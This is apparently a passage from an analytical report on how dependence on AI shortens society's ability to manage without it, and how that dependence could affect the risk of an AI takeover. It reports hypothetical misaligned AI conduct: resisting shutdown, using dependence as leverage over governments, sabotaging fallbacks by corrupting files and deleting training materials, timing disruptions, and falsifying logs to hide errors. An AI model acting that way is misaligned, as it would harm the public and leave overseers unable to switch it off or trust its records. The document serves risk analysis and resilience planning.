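W is the firm's own capital, K is the capital the insurer provides, λ is the insurer's mark-up and q is the probability that an audit reveals the firm's true skill. Suppose a hypothetical firm has €1 million of its own and €4 million from an insurer whose mark-up is 25 per cent. Without an audit, the formula gives €1 million, however much the insurer adds. An audit with a 50 per cent chance of revealing the firm's skill raises this to €3.5 million, and one that is certain to reveal it raises it to €6 million. A large insurance policy is therefore no evidence that a firm has kept its skills unless somebody has examined its training logs, staffing rosters and drills.

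The audit results can leak to clients through tenders and brokers' ratings, which makes the promise less necessary. In Bauer's example, the value of q at which the promise is useful over the widest range of stakes falls from 0.82 when clients learn 35 per cent of what the insurer knows to 0.155 when they learn 95 per cent. Such leaks are a problem for someone selling these certificates but good for a public programme, because clients who can see reliable audit results don't need the certificate.

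The paper is a theoretical model without data from real insurers, and Bauer works for a compliance company, which may benefit from demand for audits. The model also covers only how well people catch the AI's failures, which Bauer assumes happen independently on separate jobs, while the margin depends on how much work people can do without the AI. A radiologist may be excellent at spotting errors in an AI's drafts and still take far too long to read 250 scans without them. Insurance money may help to pay people to read the scans, but enough people with the skill still have to be available. Audits that inform an estimate of the time to survive therefore need to include work with the AI switched off.

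### A modelled "time to irreversibility"

One published figure looks as if it already measures how much time society has left. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, gives a "time to irreversibility" of 18 years, plus or minus three. The paper argues that institutions focus on visible crises, delegate more decisions to AI and gradually lose the expertise to challenge it. Common safeguards extend the figure to 25 years. These numbers come from a model, whose main equation is

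Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ(1 − δDₜ − αUₜ)

C is people's capacity to contest the AI's recommendations, and D is the share of decisions they delegate. U, which replaces the paper's own notation, is 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets the yearly losses at δ = 0.08 and α = 0.09. If people delegate everything and never practise, C shrinks by 17 per cent a year. It falls to half its original level in under four years and to a tenth in about twelve, so the date of irreversibility depends heavily on the level of C chosen as the point of no return.

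The equation also has no term that would let capacity grow, and a quantity that keeps shrinking by a fixed percentage will eventually cross any threshold. Sahoo presents irreversibility under every setting as a robust result, but it follows from the form of the equation. The timing depends heavily on the settings, ranging from 8 to 50 years.

The sources for the two loss rates do not support them well. Sahoo cites skill losses of 10 to 20 per cent a month, then derives a yearly rate of 8 to 12 per cent. A loss of 10 per cent a month compounds to about 72 per cent in a year. A few lines later, the paper gives the yearly equivalent as 60 to 95 per cent and calls its own 9 per cent conservative. One of the works cited for the monthly losses is titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", which suggests a different subject and the opposite finding.

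A test against the US federal budget has a similar problem. Sahoo reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007, about 86 per cent of all federal spending, to $92 billion in 2024. Those figures imply a total federal budget of about $174 billion in 2007, but it was more than $2.5 trillion. The 18 years should therefore not appear in an index as a measurement.

Some of the warning signs that Sahoo lists would be worth tracking, such as how long policy experts stay in their jobs and how often people challenge an AI's recommendations. Fewer challenges could mean that people have lost the ability to find mistakes or that the AI is making fewer of them. Auditors could distinguish the two by planting known errors among the recommendations and recording how many of those errors people find.

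## What the margin says about the risk of an AI takeover

The claims office that has shrunk to 30 people has a margin of about −22 days, so its customers would suffer badly if it lost its AI. That alone has nothing to do with a takeover, in which AI systems take lasting control of society away from people. An argument in five steps connects the two:

1. Essential services come to depend on AI.
2. Their margins turn negative as staff leave and skills fade.
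3. Switching the AI off would then cause serious harm before anyone could replace it.
4. People therefore hesitate to switch it off, or can't afford to.
5. A misaligned AI then needs less power of its own to prevail.

### From dependence to takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in detail that dependence on AI will grow. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to competitors that let AI decide, and governments to feel similar pressure from rival states. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to replace it. This could lengthen a service's recovery time even before it adopts any AI. If students avoid radiology for five years because they expect AI to read the scans, every hospital will find it harder to recruit radiologists.

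The claim that margins will turn negative is still a prediction, but if they do, harm follows almost by definition. The analyst has to use a recovery time that fits a takeover, because people who have switched off an AI for being misaligned can't simply restore it, and another model may have the same fault. The radiology department's margin ranged from +4 days after a quick repair to −86 days when no leading model was available. The −86-day figure may be the only one that matters in a takeover, but ordinary outages mostly provide evidence about quick repairs.

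*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual analysis that gives no probabilities, provides the clearest support for the idea that people would hesitate. It points out that an organization can have the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI but no workable way to carry on without it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore focus on whether people can, in practice, take back the work they have delegated. They add that the loss of control is "not inevitable", because independent fallbacks, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions all make stopping easier.

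Christiano's (2023) talk to AI researchers, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, comes closest to the final step. He imagines a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, would fight any war, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. He thinks that if all of these systems tried to disempower humanity, they would quite likely succeed. He expects them to have this ability even in futures that go well, where they don't try to use it.

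Christiano's systems, though, win mainly because of what they control, while the final step is about the harm people would suffer without them. Kulveit and colleagues don't make the claim in that step either, and their scenario doesn't need any AI to seek power. The final step is therefore an inference from these works, and it resembles the logic of a strike. Workers have leverage when their employer's margin is negative, meaning the employer can't replace them before the stoppage does serious damage. An AI that runs an essential service could have the same leverage over a government.

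That leverage matters most for AI systems of intermediate power, where society's dependence on the system could decide the outcome of a takeover attempt. A government could ignore a system that can only stop working in one office, and a system that could defeat every army would not need leverage.

### The case for expecting people to cope

People fighting for control of their society would ration, improvise and accept losses, as people do in wars, so a time to survive based on peacetime standards is too short. The claims office with 30 people lasts less than six days because it tries to settle all 1,000 of its daily cases. If only 300 of those are urgent, its staff can settle them by hand for as long as necessary. The other claimants would suffer, but a society that believed it was resisting a takeover might well accept that.

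A society can lose a service without losing political control. Ireland's health service relied on paper records for weeks after the 2021 cyberattack, but the attackers gained no control over the Irish state. A misaligned AI that disabled hospitals would still have to use that damage to make people obey it, and the damage might instead convince everyone that the AI was dangerous.

AI systems depend on people too. Data centres need electricity, cooling, spare parts and technicians, so an AI that shut down the power grid to pressure a government would endanger itself. Some critics of Christiano's 2019 scenario add that the most influential AI systems would have the most to lose from a collapse, and so would have a reason to prevent one.

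The evidence so far mostly favours the sceptics. Essential services got through the short outages of September 2026. In the 2023 talk, Christiano himself thought that people would probably be fine if every system trained with deep learning, the main method behind modern AI, turned on them at once then, though he didn't find this completely obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor provide the best published basis for this position, although they don't discuss dependence as a source of power for a misaligned AI. In their original essay, they describe a future in which people and organizations keep control, and in which controlling AI makes up a growing share of people's work. In their September 2025 guide to the essay, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this doesn't seem especially hard. They think people can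 intervene at many points because a new ability affects society only through a long chain of decisions. They also think many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. On catastrophic risks, Narayanan concludes in his slides, "We have work to do but we're on track."

The guide also suggests that dependence is shallower than adoption figures imply. In an American survey, most doctors said they used AI, but this included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes, which a doctor who lost the tool could type instead. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. These figures are old, but the difference between using AI and depending on it still matters when estimating a margin.

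### Where that case is weaker

Rationing works only for services that can sort urgent work from the rest. A water company can reduce pressure for a while, but people can't postpone drinking. Rationing also requires people to agree that there is an emergency. In a war they can usually see the enemy, but experts might spend weeks arguing over whether an AI system was misaligned while its users insisted it was working perfectly.

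The distinction between services and political control is convincing when the lost service is a hospital, but less so when the state relies on AI to police its streets, command its army and communicate with its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have always needed human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and that automation would weaken this check. Automation would also make it harder for a government to organize a response after losing its AI. AI's reliance on technicians protects people only until AI and robots can maintain the data centres themselves.

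The argument that people can control AI without aligning it depends on who does the controlling. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do this work, while Christiano expects AI systems to do most of it because there will be too much for people to follow. If Christiano is right, switching off a suspect AI may also switch off part of the monitoring.

Sienicki and Sienicki discuss the related claim that institutions will adapt. They accept that aviation, nuclear energy and medicine all developed ways to manage their hazards, which is a good reason for caution about predictions of catastrophe. But institutions can improve and still fall behind if the demands on them grow faster. The guide's example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the large costs of failing to modernize, supports both sides. Institutions this slow may take a long time both to become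 dependent on AI and to recover from losing it.

The published replies to Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly about other questions. Scott Alexander is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes far more capable than people. According to the guide, one of his main disagreements with Narayanan and Kapoor is whether AI will learn to improve itself. They think outside limits would still hold if it did, but admit that they are more likely to be wrong in that case. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but expects AI to change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. A hospital could be unable to cope without AI whichever side is right.

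### A positive margin does not prove safety

The supply-chain method assumes that a lost component only stops working, but a misaligned AI might also sabotage the system that replaces it.

Suppose the claims office still has 80 people, 20 days of survival time and a margin of +6 days. Before anyone switches the AI off, it corrupts some of the case files, so each person can settle only 9 cases a day instead of 10. It also deletes the training materials, which adds three days to the 14 needed for training. The office now lasts 4,000 / (1,000 − 720) = 14.3 days but needs 17 to recover, so its margin is −2.7 days, though either act of sabotage alone would have left it positive.

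An adversary can also choose its moment. An AI that wanted to disrupt wage payments would wait until the day before payday. For this purpose, the relevant figure is

worst-case margin = the smallest margin that any action open to the AI could produce

Nobody can list every such action, but analysts can get a rough answer by leaving out every resource the AI could alter. If the office keeps its manuals and its former employees' phone numbers on a system the AI manages, neither should count. A second AI system shouldn't count either if the first one administers its servers.

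Sabotage can also delay detection. In the talk, Christiano describes an AI that writes code and earns high ratings when the results look good. It could create false logs to hide its errors, or tamper with a server so that people investigating from elsewhere can't tell what happened. In the radiology example, people took ten days to notice a fault that nothing was hiding, so a deliberately hidden one could take much longer to notice.

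Even an accurate worst-case margin would cover only part of the problem. Sienicki and Sienicki list six things that affect whether people can interrupt a dangerous AI. People need to locate it, observe what it is doing, have the authority to act and be able to isolate its parts. The other two are how far important functions depend on the AI and whether there is an independent fallback, and the margin deals only with these. A country that could live without AI for a year would still be at risk if it couldn't find all the copies of a dangerous system.

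Some ways of losing control to AI do not involve a shutdown. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people gradually lose influence while each AI system does its job, so there may never be a crisis that tests the margin.

### Why leaders might refuse to switch the AI off

A simple model shows how dependence could make people hesitate. Suppose leaders want to keep expected deaths as low as possible. Let p be the probability that an AI is dangerous, L the deaths it would cause if it is dangerous and stays on, H the deaths that switching it off would cause, and s the chance that the shutdown works. They should switch it off when

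p > H / (sL)

In the table, leaving a dangerous AI running would cost a million lives (all figures are invented).

| Situation | Deaths from switching off | Chance that shutdown works | Switch off if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services hold without AI | 1,000 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Services fail without AI | 100,000 | 100% | 10% |
| Services fail, and the AI resists | 100,000 | 50% | 20% |

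To stay switched on, a misaligned AI has to keep the leaders' suspicion below one in a thousand if services would hold without it, but only below one in five if they would fail and it can resist being shut down. In the second case, it needs less skill at deception and no extra weapons.

The model also supports the sceptics, because the probability of danger needed to justify a shutdown falls as the number of people the AI could kill rises. If a misaligned AI would kill all eight billion people, and a shutdown would certainly work, leaders should accept 100,000 deaths from the shutdown once the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 80,000. Society's dependence on the AI then hardly protects it from being shut down. But leaders would have to believe that the danger was that large, and many would not.

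A positive margin removes only one of the reasons real leaders might refuse a shutdown. The deaths from a shutdown would be immediate and the public would know whom to blame, while nobody would see the catastrophe it had prevented. A minister who expects to lose the next election might therefore refuse even if every service could survive the shutdown. Leaders might also refuse because a country that switches off its AI alone may fall behind its rivals. Finding out whether leaders would act requires studying who can give the order, what they would lose by giving it and what evidence they would demand.

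The suspension of Fable 5 shows that a government can order a developer to switch off a leading model and that the developer will comply within hours. It is weak evidence about reluctance to switch a model off, because few users had come to rely on such a new one.

### A negative margin does not prove danger

During the talk, an audience member objected that losing the power grid would already kill a large share of humanity. Another mentioned the simple automatic controllers that keep industrial equipment at its set temperature or speed. Christiano agreed that it isn't surprising for people to depend on technology they can't live without. He said the surprising claim is that AI systems might want to take over. The power grid has a very negative margin in many places but poses no risk of a takeover.

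The claims office's margin of −22 days would likewise be the same if its AI were perfectly honest. Dependence can increase the risk of a takeover only if there is already some chance that AI systems are misaligned. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that many AI systems are misaligned and act together, and that they would succeed 30 per cent of the time if margins were positive and 60 per cent if they were negative. Negative margins would double the risk of a takeover, from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent. If the chance of misalignment were zero, the risk would be zero in both cases.

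Evidence about misalignment has to come from studying the AI systems themselves. Christiano's main concern is how training responds to bad behaviour. If an AI crashes a server and people give it a low score, it may learn not to crash servers or to make sure nobody finds out. He thinks it is unclear which it would learn, but expects clear experimental evidence in advance if the problem is real.

The AI systems would also have to act at about the same time. If only the claims office's AI misbehaved, other companies' systems could help replace it. A negative margin in one service is therefore much weaker evidence of takeover risk than negative margins in many services that use similarly trained models.

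### Observations that would favour each side

Some of the disagreement is about facts that people could collect.

| Observation | Would support concern about dependence | Would support the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Several leading models are unavailable for two weeks | Essential services fall below emergency minimums | People ration and improvise, and essential work continues |
| A regulator orders a widely used AI off because of a serious fault | Users win exemptions because they can't manage without it | Users comply on time |
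| AI use grows for five years | Measured margins shrink | Margins hold steady or grow |
| Researchers test AI systems that believe they can avoid detection | Some tamper with logs or backups | They behave as they do when watched |

The first three rows concern dependence and the last concerns misalignment, so the results could well be mixed. If margins shrank but no AI system misbehaved in well-designed tests, the main danger would be ordinary outages. If AI systems misbehaved while margins stayed positive, people would have more freedom to switch the systems off.

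Narayanan and Kapoor also want better measurements of the present. In AI as Normal Technology, they describe plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI systems that carry out tasks, into an early-warning system that would show when AI had become capable enough to transform work in a particular field. Measuring the margin regularly would complement this by showing whether people in that field could still do the work themselves.

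### What slack costs

Keeping people who can work without AI is expensive if they have nothing else to do. To keep its margin positive, the claims office would need 72 employees instead of 30. At €50,000 each, the extra 42 would cost €2.1 million a year.

A reserve would be much cheaper. Suppose the office pays 70 former employees €200 a day for ten days of practice a year, and they agree to return within three days of an emergency. This would cost €140,000 a year. The office would be back to 100 people by day 3, and its 30 remaining employees could keep the backlog under its limit until day 5.7 on their own, so its margin would be +2.7 days. If seven of the former employees didn't come, the backlog would grow by only 70 cases a day after day 3. The office would then last until about day 30, which is long enough to train replacements.

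A decision about spending depends on how likely the loss is, which the margin does not measure. If losing the AI would cause €10 million of harm and either plan would prevent all of it, the reserve is worth its cost when the yearly chance of such a loss is above 1.4 per cent, and the extra full-time staff only when it is above 21 per cent. Practice also harms the public if people make more mistakes than the AI would have.

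Cost also affects whether a safeguard lasts. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a limit on AI gives up, the more reason companies have to get around it, and that such limits work poorly if only some countries adopt them. An insurer that pays €2.1 million for idle staff will struggle to compete with one that doesn't. Paying €140,000 would put it at much less of a disadvantage, and a rule that applied to all insurers would remove that disadvantage within their market.

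People who disagree about the risk of a takeover can still support such a reserve, because it also helps when a provider goes bankrupt or a data centre burns down. Narayanan and Kapoor say they care more about common ground on policy than agreement on beliefs, and preparing for outages seems a good place to find it. Outages and takeovers call for somewhat different reserves, though. A second AI provider may be the cheapest protection against an outage, but it offers little protection against misalignment if both models have the same flaw. Sienicki and Sienicki also caution that running more copies of a hazardous system can make it harder to stop. Trained people, with files and instructions that no AI can alter, are useful in both cases.
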